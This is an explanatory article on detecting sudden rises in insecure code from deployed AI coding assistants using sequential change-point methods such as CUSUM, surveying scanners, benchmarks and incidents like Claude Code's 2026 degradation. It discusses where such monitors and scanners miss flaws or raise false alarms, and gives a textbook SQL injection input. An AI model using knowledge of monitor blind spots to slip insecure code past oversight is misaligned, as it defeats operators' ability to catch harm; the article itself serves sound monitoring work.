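# Detecting sudden rises in insecure code from deployed AI coding assistants

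## The monitoring problem and its basic terms

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes or edits source code in response to requests in ordinary language. Some of this code contains security flaws, and the flawed share can rise after deployment because the developer or an intruder changed something. Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with such shifts. A monitor updates a running number after every new observation and raises an alarm once the number crosses a threshold. Engineers and statisticians developed the basic methods for factory inspection between the 1920s and the 1950s. Whether such a monitor is worth running on a coding assistant depends on how much insecure code reaches users before the alarm and how often the alarm goes off when there has been no rise.

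### What can change after release

An assistant is built around a language model, a large neural network whose numerical parameters, or weights, come from training. Users never interact with the model alone. The developer puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain text, ahead of each request. Settings control details such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Surrounding software collects the relevant files, stores the conversation and runs tools on the model's behalf. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that rules on AI mostly apply to the weights, while many changes after release are made to system prompts, safety classifiers and the routing that sends a request to one model or another.

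Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding assistant, got worse in this way in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4, engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, they shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, they added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of the assistant's text, and a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

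The caching bug passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the prompt line passed several weeks of internal testing. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked inconsistent, and Anthropic found the early reports "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". The post is evidence that an assistant's coding can get worse without tests catching it, but it covers coding quality in general and gives no figures on security flaws, so it doesn't establish that the code became less safe.

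A test at release covers only the configuration that the developers tested, not a system prompt that somebody writes six weeks later. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the configuration has changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that lets an outside party verify that the model on offer is the one in the published safety evaluation. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered ten documented releases in succession under the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months.

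Undisclosed changes also seem to be fairly common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of these changes. The paper also describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

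This method is very sensitive and costs little to run, but new hardware can shift the probabilities after the letter "x" as easily as sabotage can. The shift also doesn't show whether the assistant now writes more dangerous code, so detecting that change requires examining the code itself.

### What the monitor counts

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its owner did not intend. A standard example is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that lets users search for their own items by name. The program builds its database command by putting the user's text between quotation marks. If an attacker types `name' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after "name" ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command.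 Because 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every owner's items. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the user's text separately from the command, so the database treats it as data.

SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). It is also easy to miss, because the flawed program works correctly for any name without an apostrophe. A developer who tests it with a few ordinary names will see nothing wrong and accept the code.

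An *insecure output* is a piece of generated code with at least one flaw of the kind being counted, and the *insecure-code rate* is the share of outputs that are insecure. The monitor depends on a *scanner*, an automatic tool that classifies code as insecure or not.

### The formal problem

Put the assistant's outputs in order and write 1 for an insecure output and 0 for a secure one. Up to some unknown moment, the *change point*, each output has probability p0 of being a 1. From then on the probability is p1, which is higher:

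P(Xₙ = 1) = p0 for n < γ, and p1 for n ≥ γ

Here Xₙ is the mark on the nth output, and γ is the position of the first output after the change. If the rate never changes, γ is infinite. This basic version assumes that the marks are correct and the outputs are independent of one another. These assumptions make the mathematics tractable but are at best roughly true of a real assistant.

The people running the monitor see only the marks, not the rate. After each output, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for the next output, and its rule for deciding can use only the marks so far. Mathematicians call such a rule a stopping time. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a rule for which the decision to stop at observation n depends only on the first n observations. Analysts who search a finished record for a change have an easier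 task because they can also use the observations that came after it.

Three terms describe how well a rule performs. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when the rate has not changed; the tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes it as declaring the change before it occurs. *Detection delay* is the number of outputs, or the time, between the change point and the alarm. The *average run length* is the mean number of outputs until an alarm when nothing has changed. If operators restart the monitor after each false alarm, it is also the mean number of outputs between false alarms, so a longer one is better. A false alarm can still come sooner than the mean. With most rules of this type, a monitor with an average run length of one million outputs has roughly a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within its first million.

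Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but makes false alarms more frequent. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated stream whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a shift far too small to see by eye. With the threshold at 2, their monitor detected the change 60 observations after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112. The exact numbers come from a single simulated run and partly reflect chance, but the tradeoff is general.

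The calculations use one running example with invented numbers. An assistant normally produces insecure code in 1% of its outputs (p0 = 0.01). At the change point, the rate jumps to 3% (p1 = 0.03). Its operators tolerate one false alarm per million scanned outputs, so they require an average run length of one million.

A natural rule, raising an alarm when a block of 100 outputs contains three or more insecure ones, is bad at detecting a tripling in the rate of insecure code. At the normal rate of 1%, about 8% of blocks reach three by chance, causing a false alarm roughly every 1,300 outputs. At the tripled rate of 3%, about 42% of blocks still contain fewer than three and raise no alarm.

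### Why repeating an ordinary test goes wrong

A conventional statistical test works on a fixed batch. Suppose the operators scan 1,000 outputs to test whether the rate of insecure code is still 1%. If it is, they expect ten insecure outputs, and 16 or more will occur by chance just under 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would raise an alarm at 16. This is reasonable for a single check, where the operators accept a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm.

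The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. If they repeat the test every day on 1,000 new outputs, it will raise a false alarm every 20 days on average, or about 18 times a year, even when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm in any 30 days is about 79%. One false alarm per 20,000 outputs is fifty times as many as the running example allows.

A stricter limit fixes this. If the operators raise an alarm only when at least 22 of a day's 1,000 outputs are insecure, false alarms fall below one per million outputs, and a jump to 3% still triggers the alarm on about 95% of full days at that rate. A strict daily batch therefore works fairly well for the change in the running example. Its main drawback is that it cannot detect the change until the batch is complete.

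The daily test is slow to detect smaller rises. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the daily count averages 15 and reaches 22 on only about one day in twenty, so the alarm takes about twenty days to go off. By then the assistant has produced around 300 insecure outputs, compared with the 200 expected at the original rate. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, but the daily test misses it because it considers each day's count separately.

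### From control charts to language models

A daily count with a strict limit is essentially a control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at the Bell telephone company in the 1920s and described in a book (Shewhart, 1931). An inspector plots a figure for each sample from the production line, usually with limits three standard deviations above and below the average, and looks for a cause when a point falls outside. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a stable process produces such a point about once in 370 samples. Xie and colleagues call the chart's weakness "information loss" because each decision uses only the current sample, which matters most when the change is small.

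Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) addresses a related problem, in which an inspector has to decide between two hypotheses about a lot, say that 1% or 3% of the items are defective. The inspector adds up the evidence item by item and stops as soon as the total reaches an upper or lower boundary, rather than fixing the sample size beforehand. This uses all the past data, but it assumes that one of the two hypotheses has been true from the start, and the test ends once the inspector chooses one. If an assistant behaved well for its first month, it would pass and the test would end, so it would miss a rise in the rate of insecure code in the second month.

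E. S. Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) joined the two ideas. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, accumulates evidence across observations, as Wald's does, but it never stops to declare the process sound, and it prevents a long good record from masking a later deterioration. Page derived the procedure heuristically. Xie and colleagues recount that other statisticians later proved that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter detection delay, by one standard measure, provided the observations are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known.

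The proposal to apply these methods to deployed language models is recent. Yao Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed model is a process that unfolds over time, and that its operators should ask whether its behaviour has changed as well as whether a given answer is good. Xie proposes scoring each interaction for some property of interest, estimating how the score behaves in normal service, and running a sequential alarm on the stream of scores. An alarm might lead to an audit, a fallback, human review or the suspension of a feature. Xie's scores concern calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), invented facts, refusals and fairness. They do not cover insecure code, but a scanner's 0 or 1 can be used as the score without changing the method.

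Xie wrote the piece as an invited discussion for the journal *The American Statistician*. It is a position paper with no experiment, so Xie did not monitor a model, measure delay or count false alarms. The paper establishes that the problem suits these tools, which is useful but much weaker than showing that they work.

Xie also acknowledges that the classical model fits badly in some respects. Prompts depend on earlier answers, users adapt, and the mix of requests drifts, so the relevant change may be in how the score behaves *given the past*, and a baseline estimated once may become outdated. For example, a user who asks for twenty database functions in one session may get the same SQL injection flaw in all twenty. A monitor that assumes independent outputs would treat the resulting twenty 1s in quick succession as twenty separate pieces of evidence, when there was really only one.

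## Measuring how often generated code is insecure

If an assistant writes twenty database functions with the same SQL injection flaw, the monitor can record twenty insecure outputs or one, depending on what its operators count as an output. The operators must also choose which flaws to count, how serious a flaw must be, and which scanner to use. Any of these choices can change the measured rate of insecure code several-fold, even if the assistant stays the same.

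### What counts as one output

The smallest unit in common use is a completion, the function or snippet that a model writes in answer to one request. Public repositories keep no record of completions, so researchers who study real projects count files, commits (saved batches of changes) or pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) started from more than 33,000 pull requests by AI agents. When an agent works alone for an hour, the whole session may be the natural unit.

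A larger unit gives a flaw more chances to appear. Suppose each function has a 0.5% chance of being insecure, independently of the others. A commit with m functions is then insecure with probability

1 − (1 − 0.005)^m

which is 0.5% for one function and 9.5% for twenty. If an update makes the assistant write longer commits, a monitor that counts commits will register a rise although each function is as safe as before.

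Smaller units have a different problem, because flaws cluster. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used static analysers, which examine code without running it, to check 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories. The analysers flagged 22,687 new security issues in only 5,142 commits, an average of more than four per affected commit. Counting affected commits instead of issues means one cluster isn't counted several times, but the operators then have to track commit length.

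Assistants often edit existing files, so scanning only the finished file would attribute existing flaws to the assistant. Liu and colleagues therefore ran their analysers on each file before and after the commit, and counted an issue only if it was new and lay on a line the commit had changed. A monitor on live edits needs to make the same comparison.

### Which flaws count

Most scanner alerts are not dangerous. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues ran the analyser CodeQL on code that was probably AI-written and on human code of similar size from the same repositories. The AI code had about a quarter fewer alerts per 1,000 lines (10.04 against 13.56), but almost the same number of high-risk alerts (0.514 against 0.52).

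About one in twenty alerts on the AI code was high-risk, while 45% concerned unused variables and other code that has no effect. If operators tracked the total number of alerts, a drop of about 12% in alerts about code that has no effect would cancel out a doubling of high-risk alerts.

Counting only the severe rules helps, but a rule matches a pattern in the text, and a match doesn't establish whether an attacker can exploit the code. Liu and colleagues give two examples, both from commits by GitHub Copilot. One commit ran a command through the operating system's shell, which is dangerous if a user can influence the command. This command was fixed text, so there was nothing to exploit yet. The other commit, in a Microsoft project, inserted a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL query. A monitor for serious flaws should mark the second commit 1 and probably the first 0.

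Code that does not work is hard to classify as secure or insecure, since nobody can attack a server that never starts. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, fed analyser alerts to models while they were writing code. One of their test sets, BaxBench, has models write complete web applications and then runs real exploits against them. With the alerts, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that an exploit broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. The share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, because following one alert made the servers unreachable. Among the working applications, about 41% were insecure before and about 40% after. A monitor that counts broken code as not insecure would therefore have recorded a large improvement, even though the working applications were barely more secure.

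### How scanners decide

Static analysers differ in how thoroughly they analyse code. Bandit parses Python programs and checks their structure for risky constructions. Semgrep compares code with a library of patterns. CodeQL stores the program in a database and checks whether data from outside can reach a dangerous operation. Lunghi and colleagues note that pattern rules cannot find a missing permission check or a mistake in the program's logic, because such flaws have no characteristic text to match.

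Another approach is to run the code on an input designed to trigger the flaw. The result depends on how the program behaves, so code that only looks flawed passes. However, someone has to write a test for every task.

A language model can also read the code and judge whether it contains an exploitable flaw. Human experts do this more slowly, and researchers usually treat the experts' verdicts as correct when testing the other methods.

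### Rates on security benchmarks

The largest recent measurement is *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Ruhr University Bochum. It tested 32 models from seven developers by running the code they wrote for CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that covers 31 classes of weakness. In each task, the model receives the beginning of a source file, with a comment describing what a function should do, and writes the function. The request never mentions security. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another runs it on an attack input. Each model attempted each task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs.

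The study mainly measures what share of all programs work but are insecure. Among the newest flagship models it tested, this ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94% of Gemini's programs worked, so roughly 30% of its working programs were insecure. In every model family, the newest flagship produced more working, secure code than the oldest one.

Despite that overall improvement, some newer models did much worse than their predecessors on particular weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 worst weakness classes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage, among the newest models, although its predecessor's rate was near zero. The newest flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek all got worse at preventing attackers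 from exhausting a computer's resources. Older models had solved the task in question with a plain text search, but the newer ones treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a type of search pattern that an attacker can write to keep a program busy almost indefinitely.

These changes occurred between named releases, which a developer would announce. They still show that one class of weakness can become much more common while the total improves. A monitor that tracks only the total would miss such a jump. Counting each class separately would catch it, but would also create more chances for a false alarm.

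Some vulnerability classes can't be used to detect a decline because their failure rates are already near the maximum. Nearly every model failed nearly every time on log injection, where the program writes a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge entries. For other classes, the failure rate varies by language. Among working programs that check a cryptographic signature, 73% were insecure in Go and 4% in Python, mainly because the Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. C was the worst of the five languages for 27 of the 32 models.

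Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues had earlier used the same 119 tasks in *Smarter, but Not Safer* to test four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They generated ten programs per task and compared the chance that at least one worked with the chance that at least one was both working and secure. For the latest versions, the second was lower by 10 percentage points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet and 25.2 for Llama. These best-of-ten figures can understate the risk, because a user normally takes the first answer. For a single attempt, the difference for GPT was 14.4 points.

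Cannavale and colleagues saw no significant improvement in Llama, whose weights are public, and suspected that open models in general were not improving. The Bochum results count against this, since all five open families improved. In both studies, newer models did worse on out-of-bounds reads, where a program reads memory outside its own data. Cannavale and colleagues found this flaw in 0% of working programs from GPT-4 Turbo and 100% of those from GPT-5.2. They attribute the rise to the more elaborate memory handling in the newer model's code. However, several of CWEval's classes have only one or two tasks, so the rise may reflect a single task.

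Veracode, which sells tools for finding and repairing flaws in code, reports higher failure rates. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, almost unchanged from a year before. The best new model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time. Model size made almost no difference, and models that reason before answering did slightly better than others, at 56% against 51%. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models on 80 tasks. *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives pass rates of 63% for Python, 30% for Java, and 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another user's browser.

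Veracode benefits from alarming numbers because it recommends its own products as the remedy. Its claim that security has stalled also conflicts with the Bochum findings. Veracode's average covers a changing set of models, so it can stay flat while individual model families improve. The Bochum study follows each family on fixed tasks, which makes it the better guide to a trend.

### Rates in everyday code

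None of these percentages is the rate that a monitor would see in ordinary use, because every benchmark task offers an opportunity for a flaw. CWEval's tasks all involve a security-relevant operation, such as writing to a log or unpacking an archive. Many ordinary requests, say to rename a variable or adjust a page layout, involve none. Roughly,

everyday rate = (share of requests that offer an opportunity) × (share of those that go wrong)

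If 5% of everyday requests give the assistant an opportunity to write insecure code, and it does so in 20% of those, then 1% of everyday requests produce insecure code, which is the normal rate in the running example. The 5% is a guess, and the true share differs between a team that builds login systems and one that draws charts.

Some benchmarks select tasks even more strongly. RiskyPy, another test set in Lunghi and colleagues' work, includes a task only if an analyser had flagged a capable model's solution to it. This selection partly explains its insecure-code rates of 46% to 58% among working programs.

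Measured rates are lower in real repositories. Liu and colleagues found security issues in 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of those they scanned. These issues are Semgrep flags, not confirmed flaws, and more than a third came from one rule about how programs assemble file paths. Two of the researchers inspected 99 issues by hand and judged 86% of them real, but this is weak evidence about the security flags because 89% of all the issues in the study concerned maintainability. They also report that their pipeline missed nothing in this sample, but the sample could not have revealed a miss because it contained only issues that the analysers had already flagged.

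The true rate in an assistant's raw output could also be higher than 1.7%, because developers review and edit suggestions before they commit them and Semgrep misses many flaws. But a commit usually contains more code than one completion, which lowers the rate per completion.

Other studies of public code report quite different rates. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found flagged weaknesses in about 12% of the files it attributed to AI tools. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets. The studies differ in their units, scanners and generations of models, so the gap between 1.7% and 29.5% is weak evidence of which code was safer. Operators therefore cannot take p0 from a publication and have to measure it on their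 own assistant, with the scanner they will use later.

According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents can write much less secure code when the existing code is insecure. The same assistant can therefore have a different normal rate of insecure code in each repository.

None of this work measures how often an assistant's unedited everyday output contains a serious, exploitable flaw. A rate of 1% is plausible, but the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

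### How often scanners are wrong

Two numbers describe a scanner's errors. Its *sensitivity* is the share of insecure outputs it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of secure outputs it flags. Many papers instead report *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common flaws are in the test set, so precision measured on a benchmark does not apply to live output.

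Santos de Moura and colleagues recount an often-cited older comparison in which the SecurityEval benchmark's developers looked for specific weaknesses in Copilot's code with CodeQL and by hand. CodeQL found them in 18.46% of the samples and manual inspection in 73.84%. Even if every CodeQL finding was right, CodeQL caught only a quarter of the flaws.

Newer tests give similar results. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o and compared the labels with the output of CodeQL and Semgrep. The reviewers judged 39% of the samples insecure and Semgrep flagged 40%, but Semgrep found only 54% of the insecure samples. The totals were close because its false alarms roughly equaled the insecure samples it missed.

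The table gives sensitivity as published and false-positive rates calculated from the published precision and the share of insecure code. The rows for Lunghi and colleagues cover working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and a program counts as flagged if either Semgrep or Bandit flags it.

| Test code | Scanner | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 samples, Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 34% | 11% |
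| Same samples | Semgrep | 54% | 32% |
| Same samples | CodeQL and Semgrep agree | 30% | 6% |
| SecEvalPlus, Lunghi and colleagues | Semgrep or Bandit | 4% | 2% |
| BaxBench, same study | Semgrep or Bandit | 32% | 36% |
| RiskyPy, same study | Semgrep or Bandit | 94% | 86% |

A scanner helps a monitor only if it flags insecure code more often than secure code. On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged almost all the insecure programs but also 86% of the secure ones. On BaxBench, they flagged secure applications slightly more often than insecure ones. With such a scanner, a rise in insecure code would leave the number of flags unchanged or even lower it. The main cause was a rule against making a server reachable from other machines, which the BaxBench tasks require. Operators could switch that rule off once they noticed it, so these numbers describe an untuned scanner. Tuning would help little on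 SecEvalPlus, where most of the flaws match no pattern. In the running example, where 99% of outputs are secure, even a false-positive rate of 6% would produce far more false flags than real ones, which would lengthen the detection delay.

The measured rate also depends on which analyser is used. *PurpCode* (2025), a paper on training models to write safer code, reports that Amazon's analyser CodeGuru matched or exceeded CodeQL's detections on the same generated programs. In one program, CodeQL flagged a variable but missed a way to exhaust the machine's resources.

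Language models do better in some tests. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compares three models with three analysers and concludes that the models sometimes find more flaws, but that fixed rules are still needed to limit false alarms. Lunghi and colleagues compared a GPT-5.1 judge with two software engineers on 50 RiskyPy programs. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, while the engineers agreed with each other on only 66%. One engineer called 20 programs insecure and the other called 33, so the rate taken as correct would be 40% or 66%, depending on the engineer.

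Judges agree much more easily when the question is narrower. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each sample and agreed almost perfectly. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judge only had to decide whether a reported finding matched a known vulnerability, and it agreed with two experts on 48 of 50 findings. A monitor's judge should therefore look for a short list of specific flaws rather than decide whether the code is secure.

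Models that judge code can be biased. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if code meets its specification, rather than whether it is secure, and finds that they often reject correct code, more so with elaborate prompts. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes judges of code as sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. If the provider updates the judge model, its scores may shift that day even though the assistant has not changed. New analyser rules can cause the same problem, so operators need to keep the scanner version fixed and re-measure the normal rate whenever they replace it.

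### What can run on live output

Static analysis is the only one of these methods that can cheaply check every output soon after the assistant writes it. Lunghi and colleagues used it in a much more demanding way, running Semgrep after every completed line and restarting the model after an alert, so their timings are only a rough guide. With a fast model that normally answered in one to three seconds, responses took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long. A monitor needs only one scan per finished output, which can run in the background after the user has received the code. CodeQL has to build a database before it can scan, so it suits commits better than loose snippets.

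Attack tests cannot be used on live output, because nobody has written tests for new user requests. They work for probe prompts, a fixed set of requests that the operators send repeatedly. Santos de Moura and colleagues generated 95,200 programs with eight commercial models on a budget of $600, less than a cent per program at discounted batch prices. At that rate, one pass through all 119 CWEval tasks would cost about 75 cents, plus the computing time for the tests. Operators can run such a pass every hour, but it measures the assistant on chosen tasks rather than on what users receive.

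A model judge needs at least one model call for each output it checks. Operators can reduce the number of calls by sending it only the outputs that an analyser has flagged. This removes many false positives but cannot find the flaws that the analyser missed. To find those, operators also have to send the judge a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

Human review is too slow to check every output. At five minutes each, a million outputs would take one reviewer about 42 working years. Experts are more useful for measuring the scanner's errors, though this also takes many reviews when flaws are rare. If 1% of outputs are insecure, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten insecure ones, and estimating the scanner's sensitivity from ten cases gives a standard error of around 16 percentage points.

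Published vulnerabilities appear later than the other evidence. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traced 78 of them to AI-written code between May 2025 and late March 2026. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. These are confirmed flaws in real software, but a rate can't be calculated without the total number of AI-written outputs, and the count also rises when people use the tools more. The delay can be long even before publication. The SQL query that Copilot wrote for the Microsoft project stayed in the code for several weeks before a maintainer removed it.

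## How the cumulative sum test accumulates evidence

Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, converts the scanner's 0s and 1s into one running number. Each insecure output raises the number by a fixed amount, and each secure output lowers it by a much smaller amount. Both amounts follow from the two rates of insecure output that the monitor has to tell apart. We assume for now that the scanner makes no mistakes.

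### The score for a single output

In the running example, an insecure output has a probability of 3% after the change and 1% before it, so it is three times as likely at the raised rate. A secure output has a probability of 97% after the change and 99% before it, so it is 0.98 times as likely. These two numbers, 3 and 0.98, are likelihood ratios. If the outputs are independent, the ratio for a whole series is the product of the ratios for its members. Sums are easier to handle than products, so statisticians take the natural logarithm. This gives the *log-likelihood ratio*, the evidence that one output provides for the raised rate over the normal rate:

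Zₙ = ln(p1 / p0) if output n is insecure

Zₙ = ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)) if output n is secure

With p0 = 0.01 and p1 = 0.03, an insecure output adds 1.099 to the sum and a secure one subtracts 0.0204, so one insecure output offsets about 54 secure ones. The scores differ this much in size because a secure output is nearly certain at either rate, which makes it weak evidence of which rate holds.

The argument for using this score starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Xie and colleagues use to motivate the whole family of methods. The lemma applies to tests that choose between two fully specified distributions. Among such tests with the same false alarm probability, the one that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold misses a real difference least often.

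The score's mean per output is 0.01 × 1.099 − 0.99 × 0.0204 = −0.0092 before the change and 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = +0.0132 after it. The mean is negative before and positive after for any two different distributions, so a sum of these scores tends to fall while the assistant is normal and rise once it has deteriorated. The mean after the change is the *information per output*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. The larger it is, the fewer outputs the monitor needs to detect the change. A jump from 1% to 10%, scored with its own weights, provides 0.144 per output, eleven times as much as the jump to 3%.

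### Why the sum never falls below zero

A plain running total of the scores would be a poor monitor. Over 100,000 outputs at the normal rate, it would fall to about −920. If the rate then jumped to 3%, the total would take about 70,000 outputs to return to zero, and about 2,100 of those would be insecure.

The CUSUM prevents this by replacing any negative total with zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), starting from S₀ = 0

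The monitor raises an alarm at the first output for which Sₙ reaches the threshold h.

The reset follows from not knowing when a change began. If the operators knew that it began at output k, they would add up the scores from k onwards and ignore everything earlier. Since they don't know k, they could try every possible starting point and keep the largest sum. The recursion does this search with one stored number, rather than a separate total for each past output, because the best starting point stays the same until the sum from it turns negative. It is then better to start afresh with the next output, which is what the reset does. As Xie and colleagues point out, Sₙ is also the height of the plain running total above its lowest point so far.

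A threshold of h = ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 keeps false alarms well below one per million outputs. Twelve insecure outputs add up to only 13.2, so an alarm takes at least 13 since the last reset. Thirteen add up to 14.3, which is enough if no more than 22 secure outputs fall among them. If the insecure outputs are further apart, more of them are needed. At the raised rate of 3%, the sum gains 0.0132 per output on average and takes roughly 13.8 / 0.0132 ≈ 1,050 outputs to reach the threshold, about 31 of them insecure.

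Software and papers scale the statistic differently, so a threshold from one can be wrong for another. *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (Romano, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2023) uses the same recursion for 0/1 data but doubles every score, so the equivalent threshold is 27.6. Other papers multiply the ratios instead of adding their logarithms, so the equivalent threshold is 1,000,000.

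The calculation relies heavily on the outputs being independent. If one session yields twenty copies of the same flaw, the CUSUM raises an alarm at the thirteenth, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Xie and colleagues describe a version for dependent data that replaces p0 and p1 with the probabilities given the preceding outputs. Suppose an assistant that has just written a flaw repeats it in the same session 60% of the time at the normal rate and 65% of the time at the raised rate. The second flaw then adds only ln(0.65 / 0.60) = 0.08, instead of 1.099. Operators rarely have enough data to estimate such probabilities well, so it is much easier, though cruder, to count each session once.

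### A short run by hand

The following invented series has three flaws in its first 300 outputs, which matches the normal rate of 1%. The change point is output 301. A threshold of 4 keeps the example short, although it would cause far too many false alarms in practice.

| Insecure output | Secure outputs since the previous flaw | S just before | S just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 61 | 0 | 1.10 |
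| 181 | 118 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 240 | 58 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 318 | 77 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 341 | 22 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| 365 | 23 | 1.28 | 2.38 |
| 402 | 36 | 1.64 | 2.74 |
| 421 | 18 | 2.37 | 3.47 |
| 447 | 25 | 2.96 | 4.06 |

Each of the first three flaws raises the sum to 1.10, and the next 54 secure outputs bring it back to zero. From output 318 onwards, flaws come too close together for the sum to return to zero. For example, the 22 secure outputs between the flaws at outputs 318 and 341 lower the sum from 1.10 to 0.65, and the flaw at output 341 raises it to 1.75. The sum reaches 4.06 at output 447, and the monitor raises the alarm 146 outputs after the change point. With h = 13.8, the alarm would have come about 740 outputs later at the raised rate.

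The path of the sum also indicates when the change began. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) mentions this as a practical advantage of plotting the CUSUM against time. The last zero before the alarm was at output 317, so the change most likely began at output 318. It actually began at output 301. With 0/1 marks, the estimate always falls on an insecure output, because a secure output at zero leaves the sum at zero. At a rate of 3%, the first flaw comes 33 outputs into the change on average, so it is normal for the estimate to be somewhat late.

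The estimate can also be wrong by much more. The sum from output 240 to the alarm is only 0.47 lower than the sum from output 318, so the observed series is just 1.6 times less probable if the change began at 240. The two sums differ only by the scores of outputs 240 to 317, so collecting more outputs after the alarm would not help to choose between the two starting points.

Operators would therefore do better with a range than with a single number. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct one by testing each past output as a possible change point and keeping those the test does not reject. Their method works with any detection rule, and operators don't need to know the raised rate. Earlier methods applied only to the CUSUM, assumed that both rates were known, and produced ranges that missed the change point too often in Saha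 and Ramdas's experiments. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) also removes the need to know the distribution before the change.

Saha and Ramdas prove that if a monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, as a CUSUM is, no such range of past outputs can contain the change point with, say, 95% probability in every case. This is because the change may not have happened yet when the alarm is raised. Their guarantee covers only alarms that follow a real change, and operators can't tell from an alarm alone whether a change has occurred.

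Even a rough estimate of when a rise began can help identify the change that caused it. The three changes that degraded Claude Code in the spring of 2026 were about three weeks apart. On a service that scans thousands of outputs a day, an estimate that was off by a few hundred outputs would rarely point to the wrong change, provided that each change reached all users at once.

### What other rules do with old evidence

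The CUSUM keeps all the evidence since its last reset and discards everything earlier. The main alternatives use different cutoffs, and the best choice depends on the size of the rise.

The Shewhart chart uses only the latest sample. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, it has the highest possible chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. If each sample were a single 0/1 mark, the chart would have to raise an alarm at every flaw or never. The operators therefore need to group marks into batches, and the batch size determines which jumps the chart detects well.

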